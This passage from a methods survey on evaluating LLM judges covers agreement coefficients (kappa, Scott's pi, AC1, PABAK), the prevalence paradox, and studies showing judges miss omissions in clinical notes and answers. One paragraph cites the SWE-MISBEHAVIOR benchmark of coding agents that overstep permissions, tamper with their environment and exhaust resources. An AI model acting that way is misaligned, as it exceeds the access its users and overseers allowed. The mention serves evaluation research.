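Judge B therefore ranks first by kappa, despite its lower accuracy. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreements to those expected by chance. With Judge A's label frequencies, we would expect 292 disagreements by chance, and it had 151, or 52%. Judge B uses the error labels more often, so we would expect 369, and it had 176, or 48%. Judge B's lead is small relative to the margin of error of each kappa, which is 0.06 to 0.08.

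### Other definitions of chance

Scott's pi assumes that both raters draw their labels from one shared distribution, which we estimate by averaging the human and judge shares. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) used kappa in an early version of *Judging the Judges*, then switched to pi because kappa estimates each rater's frequencies separately. This means kappa partly adjusts for a judge's habit of overusing a label, and that habit is part of what they wanted to measure. Pi is never higher than kappa, and the two are equal when the raters' label frequencies match.

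When two raters each give every unit one label, Krippendorff's alpha is pi with a small correction for sample size, which is less than 0.001 on 1,000 units. Alpha is more useful when there are more raters, gaps in the data or several labels per unit.

The uniform-chance coefficient assumes that every label is equally likely, so chance agreement is 1 divided by the number of labels. Researchers usually call the two-label version PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa).

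The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, which AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* presents as a "paradox-resistant" alternative to kappa. If q is a label's average share across the two raters and n is the number of labels,

chance agreement = sum over all labels of q × (1 − q) / (n − 1)

As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, AC1's estimate of chance agreement can never exceed 0.5. With four labels the limit is 0.25, which the estimate reaches only when all labels are equally common. AC1 is therefore never lower than the uniform-chance coefficient.

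The last column of the table applies each coefficient to a judge that calls every unit correct.

| Coefficient | Chance, Judge A | Judge A | Chance, Judge B | Judge B | Always "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.708 | 0.48 | 0.631 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Scott's pi | 0.710 | 0.48 | 0.632 | 0.52 | −0.07 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.710 | 0.48 | 0.632 | 0.52 | −0.07 |
| Uniform chance | 0.250 | 0.80 | 0.250 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
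| Gwet's AC1 | 0.097 | 0.83 | 0.123 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Uniform chance is the same for every judge, so this coefficient always ranks judges in the same order as accuracy. AC1 puts Judge A first partly because Judge A labels more units as correct, which makes the labels more uneven. Uneven labels raise chance agreement under kappa but lower it under AC1. At equal accuracy, a judge that overuses the most common label therefore scores lower on kappa and higher on AC1. Judge B's AC1 is barely higher than that of a judge that never finds an error.

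A coefficient's value means little unless the coefficient is named. Many papers describe kappa values with a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect" (reproduced in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*). Landis and Koch admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary. On this scale, Judge A's agreement is moderate by kappa and almost perfect by AC1, even though both are calculated from the same labels. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing values of the two coefficients or applying the kappa scale to AC1.

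### The prevalence paradox

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two ways kappa can behave unexpectedly. The better known is that kappa can be low even when agreement is high, if one label is very common. Suppose 95% of units are correct, 2% missing, 2% irrelevant and 1% incorrect, and each judge treats each kind of unit as before.

| Measure | Judge A, 80% correct | Judge B, 80% correct | Judge A, 95% correct | Judge B, 95% correct |
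|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

Both judges become more accurate but their kappas fall, and kappa now ranks Judge A first because Judge B's false alarms matter more when there are few errors to find. If the mix of errors stays the same as in the running example, the ranking by kappa switches when about 14% of units are faulty, and the ranking by accuracy switches at about 29%. A developer's choice between judges therefore still depends on the label distribution when it is based on kappa.

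The other paradox concerns raters with different label frequencies. According to *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa*, two pairs of raters can agree equally often, yet the pair with more similar frequencies can have the lower kappa. Suppose people call 70 of 100 answers faulty. One judge misses 15 of them and raises 15 false alarms, so it also calls 70 faulty. A second judge misses 30 and raises no false alarms, so it calls only 40 faulty. Both judges agree with people on 70 answers, but kappa is 0.29 for the first, whose total matches people's, and 0.44 for the second.

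### Should a low kappa be dismissed as a paradox?

Several recent studies of language models replace or supplement kappa because of the paradox. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) replaces it with AC1. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 because its test sets are deliberately skewed. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) keeps kappa but adds PABAK and AC1.

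A low kappa on a rare label can also reflect a real failure by the judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, compares Gemini-3-Flash's labels with human ones. Kappa was 0.85 for violations in reading files and 0.37 for failures to follow instructions, but −0.01 for tampering with the computing environment and −0.02 for exhausting its resources. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the paradox, because those violations were rare and raw agreement was high.

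Suppose human annotators mark 2 of 100 runs as violations, and the judge marks 2 different runs. They agree on 96 runs, chance agreement is 0.961, and kappa is −0.02. The judge found neither violation, so a kappa near zero describes its performance fairly. AC1 would be 0.96 for the same labels. The main weakness of this result is that two violations are too few to estimate how often the judge finds them, and a different coefficient wouldn't fix that.

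The same problem arises when a rater uses only one label. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 for some tasks on which one of two human annotators used only the more common label, and relies on AC1 and raw agreement to show that the annotators were reliable. Kappa is always zero in such a case, because a rater who uses only one label agrees with the other rater exactly as often as chance predicts. The annotator may have been right almost every time, but their labels provide no evidence that they could recognise the rarer category.

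Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, tested the coefficients on simulated annotators who each marked a label as present at random 20% of the time. A coefficient based on pooled label frequencies, like Scott's pi, averaged −0.007, while PABAK averaged 0.36 and AC1 0.53. Menzner and Leidner don't consider this an error in AC1, because zero means something different for each coefficient. They recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and using others to check how much the choice matters.

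Researchers also cite uneven label frequencies as a reason to use kappa. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) prefers kappa to F1 on the grounds that kappa is robust to class imbalance. A judge can't get a high kappa by always choosing the common label, but kappa can still change when that label becomes more common, which is what its critics object to.

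### Five statistics that are one number

Rao and Callison-Burch show that when there are only two possible labels, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's, Kendall's (in its version for tied ranks), the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are always equal. Papers often report several such correlations between a judge's labels and human labels, which can look like several pieces of evidence.

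With only two labels, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations are equal, and phi and the binary Matthews coefficient are other names for Pearson's correlation. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks. All units with the same label share one average rank, so ranking replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, and Pearson's correlation doesn't change when we shift or stretch the scale. Kendall's correlation counts pairs of units that the two raters put in the same or the opposite order, but with two labels the counts reduce to Pearson's formula.

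Kappa is slightly different. If h is the share of units that people call faulty and j is the share that the judge flags,

phi = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (2 × √(h × (1 − h) × j × (1 − j)))

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (h × (1 − j) + j × (1 − h))

Phi and kappa have the same numerator. Their denominators are equal when h = j, and otherwise kappa's is larger, so kappa is closer to zero. If we merge the three error labels of the running example into "faulty", Judge A flags 12.6% of units and people flag 20%. Judge A's phi is 0.518 and its kappa is 0.499. Judge B flags 23.2%, which is closer to the human share, and its phi (0.531) and kappa (0.528) are almost equal. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore describe kappa as adding a penalty for differing label frequencies.

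This is consistent with the second paradox, where the judge with the wrong total had the higher kappa. Differing frequencies lower kappa relative to phi, but among judges with the same accuracy, the one with differing frequencies can still have the higher kappa. In the paradox, the judge with the wrong total has a phi of 0.53 and a kappa of 0.44, while the other judge's phi and kappa are both 0.29.

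With three or more labels, the statistics are no longer equal. Ranks depend on how common each label is, so Spearman's correlation differs from Pearson's. Error labels also have no natural order, as Deng and colleagues pointed out for the SemEval labels, so any numbering is arbitrary. If we number the labels correct 0, missing 1, irrelevant 2 and incorrect 3, Pearson's correlation with the human labels is 0.52 for Judge A and 0.59 for Judge B. If we swap the numbers for missing and incorrect, both correlations become 0.49, so Judge B's lead depends on the numbering.

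A version of the Matthews coefficient for several labels doesn't require numbering them. It has the same numerator as kappa, but its denominator is the square root of [(1 − the sum of the squared human shares) × (1 − the sum of the squared judge shares)]. It gives 0.50 for Judge A and 0.52 for Judge B, close to their kappas.

Kappa also depends on how you treat a third label. In the 100-item table where a judge may answer "cannot tell", Rao and Callison-Burch get a kappa of 0.416 if they drop the items with that answer, 0.394 if they count the answer as "unmet" and 0.370 if they keep all three labels.

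### Does chance matter if the human labels are the standard?

Collot and colleagues argue that kappa, pi and alpha are the wrong measures for choosing a judge. These coefficients show how consistently two raters label the same items, without taking either rater's labels as the truth. A developer who does take the human labels as the truth wants to know how accurate the judge is, and Collot and colleagues call correction for chance "irrelevant" for that purpose. They also object that kappa can fall towards zero when a label is rare, even if the judge handles that label well.

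Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting accuracy together with kappa. Accuracy can be high just because one label dominates. The gap between kappa and phi reflects how far the judge's label frequencies differ from the human annotators'.

This disagreement is partly about terminology. Youden's J, which Collot and colleagues prefer, also sets a chance level, since it is zero for a judge that ignores the text. They object to a chance level that changes with the label distribution. That objection is strong when choosing between judges, since changing the share of correct units from 80% to 95% reversed kappa's ranking in the example. The gap between kappa and phi is also a weak reason to report kappa. For Judge A it is only 0.019, while the totals of 126 flagged units and 200 faulty ones directly show the mismatch and its direction.

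Some evidence suggests that a chance-corrected coefficient is more informative than plain agreement. Thakur and colleagues had 13 judges, two of them simple text-matching rules, mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect. Even when a judge agreed with people on more than 90% of a model's answers, its score for the model could differ from the human score by more than 10 points. When Scott's pi, a chance-corrected coefficient, was above 0.80, the difference was at most about 5 points.

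But pi was a poor guide to whether a judge would rank the models correctly. A rule that searched each answer for the reference answer had a pi of only 0.64, and a judge built on the small model Mistral 7B had 0.66. Both ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. Their errors were consistent across models, so the errors changed the models' scores more than their order.

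Kappa is most useful when neither set of labels should be treated as the standard, as with two annotators working independently. When reported with a judge's accuracy, it can still quickly show that a dominant label may explain the agreement. Comparing accuracy with the share of the most common label gives a similar warning and is easier to understand.

### Which label fails, and in which direction

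A single coefficient for the whole table combines labels that a judge may handle very differently. We can calculate kappa for each label separately by grouping all the others into one category.

| Label | Kappa, Judge A | Kappa, Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Missing | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Irrelevant | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Incorrect | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| All four labels | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The overall kappa is an average of the four per-label kappas, each weighted by the disagreement expected on that label by chance. "Correct" has nearly half the weight, while "incorrect" has 11% for Judge A and 13% for Judge B. The judges' overall kappas therefore differ by only 0.04, although Judge B is much better on false statements and Judge A is slightly better on irrelevant content.

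In the clinical study that preferred kappa to F1, three judges checked chatbots' replies to users with signs of psychosis against seven criteria, such as whether the reply validated a delusion. Gemini's overall kappa was 0.75, Qwen's 0.68 and Kimi's 0.56, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

Even a separate kappa for each label doesn't show whether a judge tends to miss errors or raise false alarms. None of the coefficients in this section changes if the judge and the human annotators swap places. If any error label counts as a flag, Judge A misses 106 faulty units and raises 32 false alarms. A judge that missed 32 and raised 106 false alarms, with the other two counts unchanged, would have the same two-label kappa, phi and AC1.

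*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends replacing kappa with specific agreement, which measures agreement separately on positive and negative ratings. Specific agreement on a label is calculated the same way as F1 for that label. It shows which label has low agreement but, like kappa, combines missed errors and false alarms into one score. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* therefore also counts "lost evidence", the relevant studies that a model wrongly excludes from a literature review. Two models with similar F1 scores can lose very different numbers of studies. Reviewers usually catch wrongly included studies at the next stage, but they never see the excluded ones.

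### A published table with three labels

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives enough detail to check these points on real data. Three language models with web search wrote reference entries for 931 papers. Simple rules classified 93.6% of the fields checked, such as author, title and year, as correct or missing. A judge built on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite sorted the rest into "fabricated", "partially correct" and "substituted" (taken from a real but wrong source). One person then relabelled 521 fields, some of them from later tests of a tool for correcting the entries.

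| Human label | Judge: fabricated | Judge: partially correct | Judge: substituted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 98 | 1 | 13 | 112 |
| Partially correct | 44 | 252 | 16 | 312 |
| Substituted | 16 | 12 | 69 | 97 |
| Total | 158 | 265 | 98 | 521 |

The judge and the annotator agreed on 98 + 252 + 69 = 419 fields, or 80.4%. Chance agreement is (112 × 158 + 312 × 265 + 97 × 98) / 521² = 0.405, so kappa is (0.804 − 0.405) / (1 − 0.405) = 0.67. Scott's pi is also 0.67, the uniform-chance coefficient is 0.71 and AC1 is 0.72. For Judge A, the same coefficients ranged from 0.48 to 0.83. The choice of coefficient matters most when errors are rare. The coefficients are much closer here because the labels are more evenly distributed, with the most common one covering 60% of the fields.

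The table also shows that the judge overused the "fabricated" label, which kappa does not measure. The judge called 158 fields fabricated, and the annotator only 112. The annotator disagreed with 60 of the judge's 158, so the judge's precision on that label was 62%, compared with 95% on "partially correct". Using the judge's labels to count invented references would therefore give too high a figure.

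Rao and Callison-Burch trace most of the disagreements to two fields. For the entry type, such as "article" or "conference paper", the judge labelled every mismatch fabricated, while the annotator usually accepted a related type as partially correct. This caused 37 disagreements in 39 fields. The other field is the DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. They attribute all 29 DOI disagreements to identifiers that belonged to another version of the same paper, which the judge marked substituted and the annotator marked partially correct. But the table contains only 16 cases with that pair of labels across all fields, so either the explanation covers at most 16 of the 29 or the table has an error. Readers couldn't have found this discrepancy from the kappa alone.

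Without the entry type and the DOI, kappa rises to 0.84, so clearer instructions on those two fields might remove much of the disagreement. But 0.84 overstates the agreement for the judge that produced the labels, because it leaves out that judge's errors on both fields.

The fields also provide a real case of the prevalence paradox:

| Field | Number | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 65 | 81.5% | 0.67 |
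| Title | 157 | 96.8% | 0.54 |
| Entry type | 39 | 5.1% | 0.00 |

Agreement was far higher on titles than on page numbers, but kappa was lower on titles. Working backwards from the published figures, we would expect about 11 disagreements on titles by chance, and there were 5. On page numbers, we would expect about 37, and there were 12. With so few expected disagreements on titles, two or three changed labels would move kappa a lot.

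Kappa is zero for the entry type, where agreement was only 5.1%, and also for the pair of annotators in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, where agreement was high. Kappa is zero whenever one rater gives every item the same label, whether the other rater agrees almost always or almost never.

### When a unit has several labels

If annotators may give a unit more than one error label, each rater's answer is a set, and two sets can partly agree. Krippendorff's alpha can take this into account through a distance, a number from 0 for identical sets to 1 for completely different ones:

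alpha = 1 − (average distance between the two raters' sets for the same unit) / (average distance between two sets drawn at random from all those used)

The result depends on which distance is used. Normalised Hamming distance is the share of yes-or-no decisions on which the raters differ, so agreeing that a label is absent counts as much as agreeing that it is present. Jaccard distance leaves out labels that neither rater used. It divides the number of labels both raters used by the number that at least one of them used, then subtracts this ratio from 1. MASI (Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items) multiplies the same ratio by 1 if the raters' label sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and 0 if they share nothing, then subtracts the product from 1.

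The table shows similarities, which are 1 minus the distance, for the three error labels.

| Human labels | Judge's labels | Hamming | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing, irrelevant, incorrect | Incorrect | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Missing, incorrect | Irrelevant, incorrect | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Missing | Incorrect | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the Apollo answer with a judge that flags only the wrong year. MASI gives this incomplete set a smaller distance than the next row, where the judge misses one error and adds another. Hamming distance is the same for all three rows, and in the bottom row it counts the shared absence of an "irrelevant" label as agreement. For error-free units, both sets are empty and the Jaccard ratio is 0/0. A developer has to count such pairs as identical or add "correct" as a label, and should state which, because most units may be error-free.

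Joint absences also make the result depend on how many labels a scheme offers. In a small worked example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators marked types of bias in four sentences, using a list of 31 types, 20 of which they never used. Average Hamming agreement was 0.91 and AC1 was 0.90. Without the unused types, agreement fell to 0.76 and AC1 to 0.65, while the coefficient based on pooled frequencies was 0.23 in both cases.

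Menzner and Leidner also calculated that, given how often the annotators used each type, the lowest possible AC1 with the full list was 0.83. Even the worst possible matching of their labels would therefore have looked like strong agreement. An unused label is evidence of agreement only if someone checked for it, so they ask researchers to state whether they fixed the list before annotation and whether they expected every annotator to consider every label.

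## Which kinds of error do LLM judges miss most?

An LLM judge that reads a whole text and gives one verdict usually misses omissions more often than false statements. A judge that checks a list of required facts one at a time can miss false statements more often than omissions. Researchers have tested judges less on irrelevant content, but judges that grade against a list of criteria often fail to flag it.

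A judge can miss an error by accepting the faulty unit as correct or by flagging it with the wrong label. In the running example, Judge A's weakest label depends on which of these counts as a miss.

| Human label | Judge A: flagged as any error | Judge A: right label | Judge B: flagged as any error | Judge B: right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 40% | 36% | 60% | 54% |
| Irrelevant | 60% | 55% | 70% | 60% |
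| Incorrect | 45% | 30% | 85% | 75% |

Judge A mislabels incorrect units more often than missing or irrelevant ones, but it accepts missing units as correct more often than the other two types. Researchers usually study the errors judges miss by planting known errors in texts and recording whether the judge's verdict or score gets worse. These tests show whether a judge notices an error, but not whether it can identify its type.

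### Omissions in clinical notes

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. The usual automatic check is an LLM judge that reads both the transcript and the note, then reports problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges notice when a note leaves something out.

They first prepared a verified clean note for each consultation, because clinicians' own reference notes often disagreed with the transcripts. They then paired each clean note with copies that each contained one error. Of the 500 pairs, 298 had a fact removed (an omission) and 202 had a fact added or altered (a commission). The main results cover 495 pairs, with 293 omissions and 202 commissions, made from 112 clean notes.

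Removing a fact was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks, so they also included partial removals. Of the 293 omissions, 150 removed the fact completely, 86 left a fragment of it, and 57 left it stated elsewhere in the note.

Eight judges, all using the same GPT-family model, covered every combination of three choices. Each judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note once, or eight times with the results averaged. None could reason before answering.

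The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the faulty note below its clean version, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows four of the eight designs.

| What the judge checked | Answer | Paired, commissions | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
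| Support and completeness | Yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across all eight designs, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The 0.500 in the top row is unsurprising, because that judge was asked only whether the transcript supports the note, and an omission doesn't affect the answer. The 0.634 in the bottom row is stronger evidence that judges miss omissions, because that judge was explicitly told to look for missing information.

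The two kinds of error came partly from different rounds of construction, which could have made the commissions easier to spot. To check this, Fox and colleagues counted only the newly built omissions, and the gap grew slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329 for the best design. They also ran that design on 300 texts from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts in which physicians labelled the errors, all of which are wrong statements. The judge caught 51.3% of the errors and flagged 10% of the error-free texts, even though it had no transcript to compare the texts with. No similar outside check exists for the omissions.

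People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by AI and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. But patient messages differ from clinical notes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Ranking a note against its twin and flagging it alone

Paired discrimination overstates what a judge can do in practice, because a newly written note has no error-free version to compare it with. The judge has to decide whether to flag the note by reading that note alone.

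For a judge that answers yes or no, paired discrimination equals balanced accuracy with two labels, (J + 1) / 2, where J is the share of faulty notes flagged minus the share of clean notes flagged. A yes/no judge asked once about both support and completeness, which isn't in the table, flagged 40.3% of notes with an omission and 31.8% of clean notes. The formula gives 0.54, which matches the judge's measured paired discrimination. In the running example, the formula gives Judge A 0.68 on missing units, 0.71 on incorrect ones and 0.78 on irrelevant ones. Judge B gets 0.74, 0.87 and 0.79, so both judges do worst on missing content.

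A judge that gives scores can compare twins more easily than it can judge a note alone. One clean note may score 9 and another 8 for reasons unrelated to errors. If an omission lowers the first note's score from 9 to 8, comparing it with its twin reveals the drop, but comparing it with other notes does not. The best of the eight designs had a paired discrimination of 0.634, but when it judged single notes, it flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

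A different threshold would not have helped much, because the area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.50 and 0.58 for all eight designs. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty note scores worse than a randomly chosen clean one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The yes/no judges that checked completeness flagged noticeably more of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged about a third of the clean notes.

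### Better prompts mostly move the threshold

Fox and colleagues tried to improve the judges by changing what they checked, how they answered, how many times they ran and how the prompt was worded. Telling a judge to check completeness as well as support raised paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.05 on average. Using scores instead of yes/no answers added about the same, and judging eight times added 0.04. But settings that flagged more faulty notes mostly flagged more clean notes too, so no combination was usable on single notes.

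One change in wording did better. A judge that the researchers already used in production was instructed that omissions are not errors. Deleting this instruction didn't help, but replacing it with one to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, compared with 13.1% after deletion alone, and the judge still flagged 12.1% of clean notes. Paired discrimination on omissions was still only 0.556.

They also used GEPA, a program in which a language model reads a judge's mistakes and rewrites its prompt. One rewritten prompt gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points below the original on 47 new ones.

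DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, found a similar pattern in medical chatbots' answers to patients. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM 70B and GPT-5 Mini to rate whether answers left out information that a patient needed. Some answers came from MedExpert, which has 540 answers on mental health and prenatal care in which clinicians had marked omissions and how harmful they were. The rest came from 1,281 conversations in HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with grading criteria written by clinicians.

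AUC was 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, a clinician would have had to read 90% to 92% of all answers, about as many as with random selection.

Adding worked examples and an instruction to search for omissions to the prompt raised Llama's F1 on incomplete HealthBench answers from 0.07 to 0.61, mainly because Llama flagged far more answers. Its AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, while GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58 after the same change, so DeLucia and colleagues' description of AUC as flat throughout is slightly too strong. But no prompt raised AUC above 0.66 for any model.

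Some disagreements with the HealthBench standard may reflect GPT-4.1's mistakes, because GPT-4.1 produced part of that standard by deciding which of the clinicians' criteria each answer met. However, the judges did worse on MedExpert, where the labels came directly from clinicians. DeLucia and colleagues tested only completeness, so their results don't show whether the same judges would have found false statements more easily.

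When judges and clinicians both called an answer incomplete, they didn't always have the same omission in mind. Their reasons fully matched in 24.6% of cases, partly matched in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. In one case, a clinician objected that advice on lifting weights during pregnancy didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge objected that it didn't say when to stop exercising and seek care. A confusion matrix counts this as agreement, but a developer who followed the judge's explanation wouldn't fix the problem the clinician found. The percentages are approximate because GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, classified the matches.

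### Why a gap might be hard to notice

Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge having no text to check when the note omits something. The judge can check a false statement in the note against the transcript, but the question "Is anything missing?" doesn't point it to any particular fact.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, had already found this weakness outside medicine. They gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. A simple program could do this perfectly by comparing the two versions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, had an F1 of 95.4% on the number sequences and 87.3% on the poems, but only 30.9% on the code changes.

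Fu and colleagues then inserted lines about Harry Potter into the poems and code and asked three of the models to find them. F1 was about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. The same models averaged about 39% at finding missing lines in poems and code, roughly 57 points lower. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in code, while a missing line leaves nothing unusual to notice.

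The proposed explanation is that models can't attend to a gap. Most language models process text using attention, which calculates, for each position in the text, how much to draw on each of the other positions. A gap has no position, so attention can't draw on it. When Fu and colleagues marked each place where they had removed something, scores rose by 35.7% on average.

This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The markers also told the models where to look, which would help under almost any theory. The missing line was still in the original document, so a model could attend to it there and still not notice that it was absent from the copy. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Developers can't use markers to find omissions, because placing a marker requires knowing where the omission is.

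Fu and colleagues also found that models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. Reviewers of otherwise good clinical notes face this harder case, in which only one fact is missing.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

If the open question is the problem, a developer can replace it with specific ones. Fox and colleagues did this in two ways.

Their pipeline starts with a model that reads only the transcript and lists the medically important facts, about 39 per consultation. Another step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades how serious omitting each remaining fact would be. The judge then decides for each fact whether the note states it fully, partly or not at all. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

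The alternative is a single prompt, written by GEPA, that tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. Without room to reason, the judge did poorly with this prompt, presumably because it had no space to write the list. When Fox and colleagues gave it that room and flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs, it found more omissions than the pipeline.

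| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

Both methods still miss most omissions. The single prompt flagged 53% of the notes where the fact was completely gone, 28% of those where a fragment remained and 7% of those that stated the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes in the last group. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the remaining mention was under a different heading, where a reader looking in the expected place would not see it, although a judge could reasonably accept a note that still contains the fact.

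The list of facts accounts for about a third of the improvement on omissions, and most of the rest seems to come from making the judge decide on each fact. On 151 pairs held out from the prompt searches, an ordinary judge had a paired discrimination of 0.570 on omissions. Giving it a list of the transcript's facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.786.

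Extra computation doesn't fully explain the gain either. Letting the ordinary judge reason raised its score from 0.570 to 0.670, and adding the fact list raised it to 0.699, still well below 0.786. Reasoning also made the judge better at detecting commissions, so it didn't close the gap between the two kinds of error.

How the developer combines the verdicts also affects how many omissions the pipeline catches. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. The difference is small because one absent fact among about 38 barely changes a note's coverage. A coverage threshold that flagged 2.1% of clean notes caught 7.6% of the omissions. Flagging a note when any critical fact was judged absent used the same verdicts and flagged the same share of clean notes, but caught 20.6% of the omissions.

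Fox and colleagues repeated some of the tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Two of the original eight designs scored 0.95 and 0.96 on commissions but only 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, so the gap isn't limited to one family of models. But Gemini was better at judging single notes. When asked to score only support and completeness, it flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of clean notes. When both methods flagged 2.1% of clean notes, the pipeline caught 22.1% of omissions and the simpler judge caught 16.5%. The pipeline may therefore add less as judges improve, although Gemini was also allowed some reasoning, unlike the original eight judges.

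The thresholds didn't carry over to real notes. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of those with a verified omission and 22.4% of those that reviewing models had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the flags on cleared notes may be correct, since a cleared note can still lack facts. When Fox and colleagues reset the single prompt's threshold on the real notes, it caught 32.2% of omissions and flagged 5.2% of cleared notes. The best of the original eight judges caught 29.9% and flagged 9.8%.

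The pipeline names the missing fact, so a clinician can check its flag quickly, whereas a low score means rereading the whole note. When it flagged a real note with a verified omission, it named that omission in 34 of 45 cases, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

Fox and colleagues designed the pipeline themselves and carried out the study at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the pipeline every time. The physician didn't know which method had given which verdict, but was also a co-author of the paper. The researchers have released the note pairs, prompts and benchmark judgements, so others can test the claims.

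### Irrelevant content

In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026) damaged answers that judges had already scored and measured how far the scores fell. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences and added irrelevant ones. The answers came from HealthBench and from WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. Both benchmarks use an LLM judge and a list of criteria.

Scores fell sharply as the share of reversed sentences grew, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant additions had much less effect. Often more than 35% of an answer's sentences had to be affected before its score fell by a quarter. Sharma and colleagues emphasise results for reversals and irrelevant additions, which don't show whether deletions are harder to detect than either.

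The weak response to padding may come from the scoring method rather than the judge. If the criteria require an answer to mention three symptoms and recommend seeing a doctor, a judge that applies them perfectly would give full marks to a padded answer that does both, unless another criterion penalises irrelevant text. The same problem occurs when F1@K counts true but irrelevant facts as supported.

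An LLM judge can also get relevance wrong. The one tested by Deng and colleagues graded pupils' irrelevant answers as partially correct. A relevance criterion is therefore worth adding, but the developer still has to check whether the judge applies it as people do.

### When omissions are easier to find

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When Rubrics Fail* that grading against criteria can make omissions easier to detect than many false statements. OpenAI's o3 answered HealthBench questions, and another model inserted one error into a copy of each answer. GPT-4.1 then graded both versions against criteria written by clinicians. The inserted errors covered 13 types and were chosen without reference to those criteria.

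The two versions got the same score in 57.7% of pairs. The original scored higher in 31.1%, and the faulty version in 11.2%. The table gives paired discrimination for some of the error types, calculated as in the study of clinical notes.

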